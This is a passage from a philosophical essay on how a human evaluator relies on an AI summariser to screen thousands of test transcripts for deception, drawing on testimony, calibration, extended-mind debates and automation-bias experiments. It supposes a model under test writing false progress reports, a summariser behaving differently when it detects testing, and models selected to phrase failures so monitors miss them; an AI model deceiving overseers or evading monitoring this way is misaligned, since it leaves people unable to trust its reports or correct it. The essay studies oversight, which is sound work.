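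The case is harder when the model under test summarises its own work, because its summary is then a self-report. Petruzella points out that any training that shapes a system's outputs about itself makes those outputs suspect, whether it trains the system to deny, to affirm or to express doubt. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced one such output, the standard denial of consciousness, back through the training of language models. The denial was almost absent from the vast text used first in training, but frequent in the small set of example dialogues used later. Šekrst takes two conditions, reference and causation, from the theory of testimony to decide when a self-report is evidence. Roughly, the words must be about the state they seem to describe, and that state must have helped to cause them.

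The evaluator can apply both conditions to a sentence such as "I ran the backup test and it passed". The sentence may describe what happened in the run, or the model may have written it because reports usually end that way. She can look for the test in the transcript, but she has no equally direct way to check a claim about the model's motives.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that language models inherit the products of human testimony but not a speaker's standing. It predicts that training will preserve the general features of a practice better than it preserves who said something, where it came from and what would count against it. If so, even a summary of another system's run may have the confident tone of a good inspector's report but lack the details needed to check it. An evaluator could guard against this by requiring the summariser to quote the lines that support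 each claim.

### Treating the summariser as a gauge

People can rely on a thermometer without asking whether it is sincere, as long as it is calibrated. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with known values and correcting for the difference. The testing body could calibrate the summariser by having people classify 300 transcripts and then running the summariser on them. If 60 per cent of the runs that score 8 out of 10 turn out to be deceptive, the evaluator can treat an 8 as a 60 per cent chance of deception, whatever the summariser's designers intended the score to mean.

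Iizuka thinks this difference lies more in how people take the output than in what produces it. People treat the source as a testifier when they take its output at face value, and as an instrument when they interpret it. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally concludes that it is about five to two, because clocks are never exact. We interpret what people say, too. If a friend calls every film brilliant, we learn little from hearing it again. The evaluator who reads "no sign of deception" can believe just that, or she can conclude that the run contains none of the kinds of deception the summariser is good at finding, which gives her a reason to look for the other kinds.

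Calibration rarely means comparing an instrument with one perfect standard. Freiman and Miller describe how laboratories produce standard time from a weighted average of several atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates. They also describe early thermometers filled with different liquids, which agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Similarly, two summarisers could agree about blatant lies and plainly honest runs but disagree about a half-true progress report. If the testing body calibrated them only on clear cases, it would miss this disagreement.

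Relying on a gauge also means relying on the people who make and maintain it. Goldberg argues that our practices entitle us to expect certain things of an instrument's designers and manufacturers, including notice of changes that affect how we use it. If the summariser's developer replaces the underlying model overnight, last month's calibration may no longer hold, and the evaluator could fairly complain if nobody told her. Users may have duties as well. Philosophers have long discussed the person who happens to read the right time from a stopped clock. Goldberg suggests that where people are expected to wind their watches, a belief based on a stopped one may not even be justified. Similarly, a summariser that labelled every run routine would usually be right, but only because most runs are routine.

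The comparison with ordinary instruments fails in one respect. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes two reasons for trusting an instrument. The first is that it works through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation sets off a cascade of electrons whether or not the user understands it, and Galileo could improve his telescopes without knowing the optics behind them. The second is that the instrument, such as a computer simulation, carries out a procedure whose principles scientists know and which they could in theory work through by hand.

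Duede argues that a deep learning model gives us neither reason to trust it. No physical law connects its output to the world, and although anyone with access can inspect its numbers, nobody can work out from them the general rules it follows. A good test record is not enough, because models that test equally well can behave very differently afterwards, especially in rare cases. The comparison with human experts also fails, since we trust experts to have good reasons for what they claim. Duede concludes that relying on such models needs a new kind of justification, not that scientists should stop using them.

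The evaluator needs to catch rare cases. Deception may occur in 1 run in 100 and take a form that none of the calibration transcripts contained. She can use the summariser as a gauge only for runs like those on which the testing body has checked it.

### A gauge that behaves differently when tested

Calibration assumes that an instrument works the same way in use as it did during the check. A thermometer can't detect that it is being calibrated. But in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could recognise an official emissions test and reduce emissions only while the test lasted. The testers' equipment was accurate, but their results were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road. Engineers and managers were to blame, since the cars had no intentions.

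A language model might also respond to signs of a test, such as transcripts that look artificial, even if nobody designed it to. If the summariser is more careful with calibration transcripts than with ordinary ones, the calibration results show only how it performs during calibration. The testing body can mix already classified transcripts, unmarked, into the 6,000, which helps to the extent that the summariser cannot pick them out.

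The philosopher Billy Wheeler (not the Wheeler who defends the extended mind) proposed that a machine counts as a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. Iizuka doubted that chatbots such as ChatGPT had this ability. The evaluator can't just share that doubt, because her job is to find out whether a language model deceives people when deception would help it. If Wheeler is right, the ability that would make the summariser a testifier would also make it a bad gauge. She would then have to ask about something like its sincerity after all, such as whether it would classify this run the same way if nobody could check.

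This worry is greatest when the summariser is a copy of the model under test, because the evaluator would have to assume the copy is honest to measure the original's honesty. She has no special reason to suspect that an unrelated summariser behaves differently under test, so she can reasonably treat its output as an instrument reading until she finds such a reason.

### Weighing advice and giving way to it

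An adviser leaves the decision to someone else, who can add the adviser's opinion to her own reasons or let it replace them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended replacement in the case of practical authority, which directs what people do. He thought an authority is useful when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by working things out for themselves, and that they lose this benefit if they weigh each direction again. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief. As *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) states her view, someone who realises that an authority believes something should believe it too, and let the fact that the authority believes it replace all her earlier reasons. Philosophers call a reason that replaces others in this way pre-emptive.

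An example shows why this is attractive. Suppose each transcript is either routine or deceptive. The summariser judges 90 of every 100 correctly, the evaluator judges 70 correctly when she reads them, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Summariser right | Summariser wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| They disagree | 27 | 7 | 34 |

When the evaluator and the summariser disagree, the summariser is right 27 times out of 34. If the evaluator must give a verdict at once, she does best to follow the summariser every time, so her own reading never changes the verdict.

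But her reading still contains information. The summariser is wrong about 5 per cent of the time when they agree and about 21 per cent of the time when they disagree. If she sends the 34 transcripts they disagree on to a panel, the panel has a chance to find 7 of the summariser's 10 errors. She wouldn't know which 34 to send if she had let its verdicts replace her reasons from the start. A defender of pre-emption could let her keep the list and believe the summariser in the meantime, which would be sensible, but that policy works because she kept judging the transcripts herself.

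Jennifer Lackey rejects the authority model and thinks we should treat experts as advisers. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, she objects that if an expert's word cancels a person's other reasons, it also cancels those that would have warned them that the expert was abusing their position. Similarly, an evaluator's unease about a mild summary of an alarming run would no longer count, just when it was most useful. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a version of the authority model against Lackey's earlier criticisms, so philosophers have not settled the matter even for human experts.

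Replacing one's own judgment with an authority's is harder to defend when the authority is an AI. Lange, in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities because they are reliable and better informed than their users. But Lange argues that the familiar objections to such pre-emption, such as uncritical deference, become stronger when the authority is an opaque system whose influence reinforces itself. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that an AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. The evaluator need not decide whether the summariser is an expert. She has to catch its errors, which gives her a reason to keep her own judgment. An ordinary user, who only wants the right answer, may not have that reason.

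To weigh the summariser's advice, the evaluator also needs something to compare it with. She has her own impression of the 60 transcripts she reads in full, but only the summariser's output for the other 5,940. Even if she means to treat the summariser as an adviser, for each of those she can do little except accept its advice or open the transcript.

### Who is to blame for run 3,000

The framings differ on who was mistaken when the run ranked 3,000th was called routine. A dispute about human research teams helps to compare these framings.

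Pritchard allows that another person can become part of someone's extended thinking, and that the resulting knowledge may still belong to the person whose thinking is extended. The philosopher K. Brad Wray (2018), in *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?*, objects that notebooks and telescopes can play this role but colleagues cannot. On Pritchard's account, a person earns credit for a belief only if it comes from her own cognitive ability and she takes responsibility for it. Wray argues that beliefs from collaborative research cannot meet both conditions, because a collaborator is a second knowing agent. When one scientist fabricates data, the others blame that scientist alone and do not speak as if part of their own thinking had gone wrong.

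Pritchard replies that extended knowledge always belonged to an individual, so it is no surprise to find one individual to blame. He adds that a scientist who secretly fabricates results was not contributing to the team's successes, so she was never the part of the process that her colleagues thought she was.

Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'*, doubts that this is enough. Sprevak imagines a laboratory head and a research assistant who work together for years, until the assistant is part of the head's extended thinking. Then the assistant, bored or too ambitious, starts to falsify data. The assistant is still part of the process but now feeds it bad information. If the process belongs to the head, the blame should too, yet everyone blames the assistant. Sprevak also notes that such fraud tends to happen after the assistant has earned enough trust that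 the normal checks have stopped.

The evaluator is also most exposed then, but her summariser doesn't fit neatly on either side of Wray's contrast. His objection applies if the summariser is a second knowing agent, in which case the testimony framing fits better, but it doesn't stop an artifact like a notebook from becoming part of her. Defenders of the overlap argument therefore have a reason to describe AI tools as simple instruments, while those who want to keep the tools outside the overseer have a reason to stress how much they resemble colleagues. But resembling a colleague doesn't mean the summariser can take the blame as the research assistant can.

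| How she treats the source | Whose mistake is the false summary? | Who may be to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of her mind | The evaluator's, like a false memory | The evaluator, unless she has the excuse that people have for an honest lapse |
| Testimony from Dan | Dan's | Dan, and the evaluator if she had reason to doubt him |
| Testimony from the summariser | The summariser's | A person behind it, if anyone |
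| An instrument reading | The instrument's | The maker, if it fell short of what users could expect, or whoever failed to calibrate it |
| Advice | The adviser's, but the decision is the evaluator's | The evaluator, if she gave the advice more weight than it deserved |

The third row shows the weakness of treating AI output as full testimony. Goldberg, quoted by Freiman, says that when a computer produces false information we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that the problem is wider. Scientists manage their dependence on each other through trust between people who can take responsibility. AI applications cannot take responsibility, so scientists can only rely on them, not trust them, and because the applications are opaque, that reliance is blind. If the evaluator thinks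 of a summary as someone's word, she may feel that somebody has vouched for run 3,000 when nobody has.

The instrument framing works better here because it makes clear who is responsible for what. An overseer who treats the summariser as an instrument can ask the developer what it misses and the testing body when it was last checked. If she treats it as part of her own mind, as the extended view does, she can still ask these questions, but they seem like questions about her own health, so she may be less likely to put them to the developer.

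### When the overseer accepts everything

Treating the summariser as separate from the evaluator therefore lets her hold its makers to account and obliges her to assess the tool before she relies on it, but her verdict may still never differ from the summariser's.

Iizuka uses a simple model to show what a listener can add. Let *a* be the share of a source's statements that are true, and *b* the probability that the listener correctly recognises a statement as true or false. She believes the statements that seem true to her and ignores the rest. The probability that a statement she believes is true is then

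*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the source is right 60 per cent of the time and the listener correctly judges whether its statements are true 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of what she believes will be true. If her judgement is no better than a coin toss, the figure falls to 60 per cent. It is also 60 per cent if she believes everything the source says, because she accepts its errors along with its truths.

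Suppose the summariser has labelled all 5,940 lower-ranked runs routine and is wrong about 60 of them. If an evaluator believes every label, she will be right about 99 per cent of the runs but miss all 60 errors. If she could tell whether a label was correct 90 per cent of the time, she would doubt 588 of the correct labels and 54 of the incorrect ones. Reading those 642 transcripts would take her 107 hours, and she would find most of the deception.

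However, she is unlikely to filter that well from the summaries alone. The summary of run 3,000 leaves out the false report and reads like any other. Iizuka also warns that people's ability to spot falsehoods may not carry over to AI, especially if they unconsciously treat it as a person. To judge the summaries, she needs some access to the runs that bypasses the summariser.

Someone can gain knowledge without such access. Lackey describes Morris, a visitor to Chicago who gets correct directions from a passer-by. Morris may now know the way, but Lackey says that he has almost nothing to do with why he is right. Page (2017), in *Defending virtue epistemology*, answers that the success here comes from the abilities of an information system that includes the knower, and says the same of extended cognition. On Page's view, an evaluator who passes on correct verdicts may know that they are correct,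 whether the summariser is part of her or a separate source.

That is enough for Morris, who only wants to arrive. But the company agreed to follow the evaluator's recommendation because she is supposed to judge the model herself. If she accepts every summary, the company could have used the summariser without her, made the same decision and missed the same 60 runs. This is true whether the summariser is called a witness, an adviser or a gauge.

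## Whether a tool that is being checked can be part of the checker

Step 2 of the overlap argument is that the overseer's tool meets the trust-and-glue conditions. One of these conditions is that she accepts the tool's output without scrutiny. If overseeing requires such scrutiny, step 2 may be true only of people who have stopped overseeing.

### Otto double-checks his notebook

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2004 that outside sources of information are not part of a person's cognitive system, because people have to protect them in a way that they don't have to protect memory and the senses. Record and Miller retell the argument in *Taking iPhone Seriously*. Several people often help make a map or a set of records, and others have access to it, including rivals who would gain by tampering with it. Anyone who relies on such a source has to guard against sabotage and deception. Natural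 selection has made people's own eyes and memories fairly reliable, so they don't usually need this kind of protection.

Clark conceded that if Otto became suspicious of his notebook and started double-checking it, the notebook would "cease to unproblematically count as a proper part of his individual cognitive economy". But he thought this would rarely matter in practice. Deception can affect the senses too, and people seldom have reason to doubt an artifact that meets the other conditions.

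The evaluator's situation is closer to the one Sterelny describes. The company that supplies the transcripts wants her to approve its model, and it may know which summariser she uses. If it tries several versions of the model and keeps the one that scores best with that summariser, it may select a model that describes its failures in phrases the summariser classifies as routine, even if nobody intends this. Nobody has a similar interest in the contents of Otto's notebook. So even if Clark is right about everyday tools, an overseer often has reason to doubt her tools.

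### Checking a phone's directions

Record and Miller argue that Clark is wrong about everyday tools too, using the example of a driver who follows directions from a smartphone. The example is fair to both Clark and Chalmers, because Chalmers has said that his iPhone meets the conditions they set out, and Clark agrees.

Record and Miller distinguish monitoring from checking. A driver who glances at the phone to see that it is still on is monitoring it, and can do so while trusting it. Checking it means comparing its instructions with information from elsewhere, such as street signs. Record and Miller use a 2012 study by Barry Brown and Eric Laurier to show how often drivers need to check. People enter the wrong destination, maps omit recent roadworks, and at motorway speeds an instruction may come too late for a safe turn. Skilled drivers look over the route before they leave, and they ignore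 its spoken directions when they turn off for petrol.

The drivers who best fit the trust condition are the ones who follow their phones' directions onto railway tracks or into the sea. Record and Miller find it strange that a theory would count the phone as part of a credulous driver's mind but not a careful driver's. A defender of the extended mind could accept this, because being part of a mind need not be a sign of good practice. People's minds include prejudices and false memories that they would be better off without. But accepting it doesn't help the overlap argument, because the careful overseer's tools would still be outside her mind.

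Record and Miller also argue that the duty to check grows with the stakes. Someone watching a medical drama needs little evidence to believe that an operation is safe, but a surgeon about to perform it needs much more. Similarly, if the evaluator is responsible, she accepts her summariser's output when shortening a newsletter but checks it when looking for deception in a model that millions of people will use. On Clark's account, the same summariser could then be part of her mind during the first task but not the second.

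Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect how much evidence a belief needs. Whichever view is right, a testing body has a practical reason to check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. So if the overseer is doing her job, the trust condition is least likely to hold in the oversight decisions that matter most.

Their remaining argument concerns past endorsement. Otto's twin Edgar, who has the same memory problems, asks his phone for the way to the museum. Unlike Otto, who wrote his own entries, Edgar has never approved the contents of the phone's map. If past endorsement is required, the phone is not part of Edgar's mind. If it isn't, Rupert's objection about directory assistance applies again.

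As a compromise, some philosophers propose that other people's endorsement can replace the user's own. A map might qualify because a community has verified it. Record and Miller answer that the user will often still have to check the result personally, and then would no longer be trusting it automatically. They add that in some cases nobody has endorsed the information, because an algorithm produced it. The summary of run 3,000 is an example, since no one has compared it with the transcript.

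One could object that this shows only that current technology needs checking. Record and Miller reply that defenders of the extended mind use current smartphones as examples, and that hardly anyone would dispute a thesis that applied only to science fiction. Better summarisers would give the evaluator less reason to doubt them, but releasing a deceptive model would still do as much harm.

### The overseer's dilemma

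These arguments lead to a dilemma for step 2. If the evaluator scrutinises the summariser's output, the summariser does not meet the trust condition, so it is not part of her mind and the overlap argument fails. If she endorses its output automatically, step 2 may be true, but she has stopped overseeing at that point. We can then explain why her oversight failed by saying that she didn't check, without mentioning the boundaries of her mind.

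Clark considered a similar dilemma about knowledge, drawn from Pritchard's work. If Otto consciously checks his notebook, it looks like outside equipment. If he doesn't, it is hard to see how he could gain knowledge from it, since he takes no responsibility for the information he gets from it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) applies the trust condition to language models and concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right, and infers that people should not endorse model output automatically. It also calls automatic endorsement the main way teams of people and AI systems fail. That claim is harder to establish, because a team can also do worse than its AI system when the person overrules correct answers.

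The dilemma doesn't apply to every tool, because the evaluator can trust some of them completely and still check the model under test. She can automatically trust software that enlarges the text of a transcript, for example, because it makes no judgment about deception. The summariser does make such judgments, and they determine which transcripts she reads.

The overlap argument, however, requires both that the evaluator trusts the tool and that the tool is the overseen system or part of it (step 3). If both are true, she relies without scrutiny on the model under test, or a copy of it, for information about the model's conduct. This is very different from trusting a pair of glasses. The dilemma is therefore most convincing in the cases the overlap argument is about.

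### Replies that keep a checked tool in the mind

If Inga is unsure whether the museum is on 53rd Street or 51st and checks a guidebook, her uncertain memory is still part of her mind. By the parity principle, Otto's notebook should remain part of his mind when he puzzles over a smudged entry. Record and Miller point out that Clark could have given Sterelny this answer but conceded the point instead. In their view, he put the trust condition above the parity principle.

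A defender who takes back the concession has to say what else makes the notebook part of Otto. Inga's doubtful memory is in her brain and connected to the rest of her thinking in many ways. For an outside object, trust was supposed to help make up for the lack of such connections. Without trust, the only remaining criteria are availability and easy access, which a telephone operator can also meet.

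If the defender does find a good substitute, the summariser could be part of the evaluator's mind even if she checks it. But the overlap would also be less worrying, because Inga's case shows that people can find errors in parts of themselves. She checks her memory against a guidebook, just as the evaluator can check a summary against its transcript. Step 2 would survive, but a defender of the overlap argument would have to explain why a shared part prevents oversight if the overseer can check it.

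Clark himself later answered, in 2015, that checking need not be conscious, because the brain constantly estimates how reliable its sources are and gives more weight to the better ones without the person noticing. An experienced evaluator might slow down when a summary seems slightly wrong, before she could say why. She would be neither scrutinising the summariser in the ordinary sense nor trusting it blindly.

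Record and Miller reply that responsible people often have to be able to explain their doubts. They imagine someone who gives correct answers to hard sums without knowing how. Someone who works more slowly on paper can justify the answer, and sometimes we need the justification. An evaluator who recommends against release needs one, since the company will ask for her reasons. Something also has to trigger an unconscious sense of trouble, and the summary of run 3,000 may not do so because it reads like all the others.

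The trust condition also requires only that people *usually* accept what a tool provides. Otto could verify one address a year and his notebook would still meet the condition. An evaluator could likewise read a random sample of 300 low-ranked transcripts and accept the remaining summaries unless the sample revealed a problem. She would be checking the summariser as a whole while accepting most of its individual outputs. Similarly, a violinist listens critically to each string while tuning, then stops thinking about the strings while she plays.

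I think this is the best reply to the dilemma. It allows the summariser to be part of her thinking when she relies on it and something she checks when she reads the sample. Record and Miller consider a related proposal, in which a driver automatically trusts the combination of the phone's instructions and the street signs. They don't object to it, but call it a dramatic reinterpretation of automatic trust. They add that some checks have to remain deliberate. For example, before take-off, one pilot reads a checklist aloud while another verifies each item, so that habit doesn't hide a problem.

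But the reply works only if the sample can change what she does. If she reads the 300 transcripts after signing her recommendation, or ignores what she finds, she has automatically endorsed the summariser throughout. The reply also covers only the kinds of output she samples. Suppose she checks the summariser's "routine" labels but never its descriptions of what the company asked the model to do. An error in those descriptions could mislead her about every label, since an action that is honest in one task may be deceptive in another.

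Other accounts change the conditions for inclusion. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account of AI extenders does not require them to meet the trust condition, which is why Margondai and colleagues prefer it for language models. Tom Roberts, whose proposal Record and Miller discuss, instead requires that the person can take responsibility for the information. He thinks that a mathematician who skilfully uses a calculating device can do this, but that people cannot do it if they don't understand how the information was produced. His condition would probably exclude the summariser, because the evaluator doesn't know how it arrives at its scores.

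Oliveira keeps the trust condition and adds maintainability, which requires the person to keep evaluating the tool for as long as it is part of her. If the tool stops being available, trustworthy or accessible, she must expel it. Oliveira argues that without this requirement, a tool could qualify as part of the mind when someone adopted it and remain so however badly it performed afterwards. The person must also stay in control, so Oliveira wants every such AI system to have an off switch before anyone couples with it.

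On this account, being part of the checker requires being checked. But constant evaluation conflicts with automatic endorsement if both apply to each output. The account makes better sense if the evaluator regularly assesses the summariser's overall performance and usually accepts its individual summaries. The conditions then give different results for three ways of working:

| Condition for including the summariser | She checks every summary | She checks 300 at random | She checks none |
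|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic endorsement | Not met | Arguably met | Met |
| Automatic endorsement and Oliveira's maintainability | Not met | Arguably met | Not met |
| Close coupling, as with AI extenders | Can be met | Can be met | Can be met |

If maintainability is required, the careless evaluator's summariser no longer counts as part of her mind. That would block step 2 in her case without improving her oversight. Oliveira recognises the practical danger that an AI system may act too quickly for people to intervene, or gradually change the preferences by which they judge it. A reviewer asked what would happen if the AI became the part that maintains the rest. Oliveira answers that designers must make it subordinate to the person from the start, but doesn't explain how.

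### How people treat AI suggestions

Several recent experiments measure how often people accept what an AI system tells them. They bear on step 2 because they show how people treat AI output in practice, including output they have been asked to check. None of them measures whether a tool is literally part of anyone's mind.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online participants a task much like an overseer's. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and had to say whether a figure beside each table, supposedly suggested by an AI system, was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion.

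Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors in which a number was misspelled or invented, and about 77 per cent of those in which the number came from the wrong year or category. They could see both kinds by comparing two numbers. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand and apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

People can therefore accept a wrong answer after trying to check it. Participants spent about as long on tables with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on tables with correct ones (55 seconds). Clark's reply might lead us to expect people to slow down unconsciously when a suggestion is wrong. These times show no sign of that, although an average over a whole screen could easily hide a brief hesitation. When an evaluator confirms that a quoted line appears in a transcript, the task is like comparing two numbers. Deciding whether the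 line is deceptive is more like applying the rules, and a high acceptance rate on those decisions might reflect a lack of skill rather than automatic endorsement.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work a rejection required. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with a less favourable view of it missed fewer errors. Because the extra work reduced rejections, a testing body should be careful about requiring evaluators to write a long justification whenever they overrule a score, as this might reduce correct objections as well as mistaken ones.

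In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with offloading, where a person delegates part of a task but keeps reasoning about it. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles designed to suggest a quick wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

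In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

| | Correct answers |
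|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| ChatGPT available and accurate | 71.0% |
| ChatGPT available and faulty | 31.5% |

The 79.8 per cent figure probably overstates automatic endorsement, because some of these people would have given the same wrong answer alone. More than half the answers from people without ChatGPT were wrong, and the puzzles were designed to produce that mistake. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that faulty advice caused errors. People with access to ChatGPT also rated their confidence higher, at 77 per cent on average against 65 per cent for those without it, even though it was set to give wrong answers about half the time.

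Of the other two experiments, one added time pressure, and the other paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Faulty advice still lowered accuracy in both, although payment and feedback seemed to reduce the surrender somewhat. Shaw and Nave think it can be rational to surrender to a better system, and participants might reasonably have expected ChatGPT to solve such short puzzles. An overseer has less excuse for deferring, because her job is to find out when the system is wrong.

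The experiments do not establish the claim, made in Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of this research, that a world in which all thinking happens inside the human mind "no longer exists". Someone who copied wrong answers from a confident classmate would produce the same results, and nobody would say that the classmate was part of her mind. Shaw and Nave themselves describe the AI as a third system of thinking outside the self.

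Another experiment, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), found that people given AI advice were less willing to admit they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the result may differ for a tool that is usually right. They also could not tell whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or mistook the AI's fluent wording for a sign that they themselves knew the answer. Only trust in the AI clearly resembles automatic endorsement, but any of the three could lead the evaluator to recommend release when she should have asked for more tests.

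These tasks were short, but an evaluator may use the same tool for months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue from earlier research that extended use of AI wears down the abilities needed for oversight. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly authorise an agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve. Someone in this state doesn't necessarily trust the agent, and might say it was unreliable if asked.

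Losing the skill would be worse, since an evaluator who wanted to start checking again might no longer be able to. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who examined bowels for growths that can become cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations done without AI before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the study doesn't establish that the doctors lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers and give them ways to preserve their expertise. These precautions would be sensible even if the decline turned out to be small.

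### Influence that survives disagreement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) suggests that a tool's errors can affect an evaluator's thinking even if she forms her own opinion first and rejects the tool's output when she disagrees. In one experiment, people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but an AI system trained on slightly biased human answers called about 65 per cent of all the sets sad.

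A group of 50 people then answered each set, saw the AI system's answer and had a chance to change theirs. When the two answers differed, they switched 32.7 per cent of the time. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, switched only 11.3 per cent of the time. Part of the difference came from the label, since people switched 31.8 per cent of the time when the researchers labelled human answers as AI output.

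By the trust condition, these participants did not endorse the AI system automatically, since they kept their own answer in about two thirds of disagreements. But the share of sets they called sad in their first answers rose from 49.9 per cent before they worked with the AI to 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials with it. They gave these later answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same set, so they had learned the bias from earlier trials.

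Glickman and Sharot found a similar result when 120 people estimated how many dots in a moving pattern were travelling to the right. An algorithm that exaggerated the number made people's own estimates more biased, while an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large, so they could not reliably report how much the biased one had affected them.

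This makes it less effective to withhold the summariser's score until the evaluator has formed her own view. Doing so can stop the score for run 812 from influencing her reading of that run. But after months of seeing the summariser describe half-true progress reports as routine, she may call them routine herself before she looks at any score. The effect might be smaller for transcripts than for faces, because transcripts take longer to judge and she can reread them. A testing body could check for this effect by comparing her first judgments with those of someone who has never used the summariser.

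People in the face experiment often rejected the system's answers but still learned its bias, so a tool can change how someone judges without meeting the trust condition.

People can also forget that an idea came from an AI system. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to each come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, and to write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot for half the ideas and half the sentences, and when they used it for an idea, they had to copy the idea from its text. About a week later, they saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with the AI's help.

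| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The participant | 92.4% |
| The participant | With AI | 64.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% |
| With AI | The participant | 37.7% |

People had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have been right half the time. They did worse than that when the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, claiming the idea as their own about 62 per cent of the time. They also credited the AI with about a third of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence. This may be partly because they saw only the sentence and used its source as a clue to where the idea came from.

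The AI's ideas had become part of these people's minds in the sense that people remember ideas they have read. But people also mistakenly claim ideas that colleagues suggested in a brainstorming session, and this doesn't make the colleagues part of them. The mistake also doesn't show that people endorsed the ideas automatically, because someone can examine an idea carefully, accept it, and later forget where it came from.

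Forgetting where an idea came from makes it harder to check later. Suppose the summariser suggests that the model hides failures only when it is short of time, and the evaluator puts this into her notes in her own words. A week later, she finds the same claim in her notes and in the summaries. If she thinks the idea in her notes was her own, she may treat the match as independent evidence for the claim. She could prevent this by recording the source of each idea when she first writes it down.

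## Whether independence requires that overseer and overseen share no parts

When the evaluator finds the same claim in her notes and in the summaries, the match is useful evidence only if her notes could have contradicted the summaries. That depends on how she came to write the claim down, and has little to do with whether the summariser is part of her mind. But under step 5 of the overlap argument, a single part shared by the overseer and the overseen system would end the overseer's independence, regardless of how she came to write the claim down.

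### Five meanings of independence

An overseer can be independent in at least five senses, and the evaluator could lose each of them in a different way:

- Separateness: the overseer and the overseen system have no component in common. The evaluator loses this if the summariser is part of her mind and has the same weights as the model under test.
- Causal independence: the conclusions of the system or the tool do not influence the overseer's conclusion. She loses this when she sees a score before she reads the transcript.
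- Evidential independence: the errors of the system or the tool do not make the overseer's errors more likely. She loses this if she tends to miss deception in the same runs as the summariser.
- Institutional independence: the overseer's appointment, pay and powers do not depend on the party overseen. The testing body loses this if the company pays for the evaluation and decides who will do the next one.
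- Ability to dissent: the overseer can reach a different verdict and make it count. She loses this if her doubts arise on Friday, the release is on Monday, and she would need 50 hours of reading to support them.

Institutional independence has nothing to do with shared parts. Welsh, in *What Is "(Im)partial Enough" in a World of Embedded Neutrals?*, worries about arbitrators, mediators and hearing officers who owe their role to a special relationship with one side, typically a party that appears before them repeatedly. A company that commissions an evaluation every year is in a similar position to that party, and its evaluator would have a reason to go easy on it even if the evaluator used no AI.

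Causal and evidential independence are easier to confuse. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions*, point out that a common cause can make opinions go wrong together even if they don't influence each other. In their example, sunny weather makes every juror see the good in the defendant. Two evaluators who never speak could make the same mistake if they both learned from the same handbook, which treats half-true progress reports as routine.

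Dietrich and Spiekermann also explain why independent judges should often agree. If two jurors are competent, one juror's "guilty" verdict makes the other's more likely, since both respond to what the defendant did. To test for evidential independence, we therefore have to hold the facts fixed. Among deceptive runs, we would check whether the evaluator is more likely to miss the deception when the summariser misses it.

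### What people can notice about their own mistakes

A check can work even when the checker shares parts with what is being checked. Suppose an evaluator adds up the flagged runs in three batches, 17, 26 and 38, and writes down 71. She adds them again from the bottom up, gets 81 and corrects the total. The second addition was a check, even though the same brain did both.

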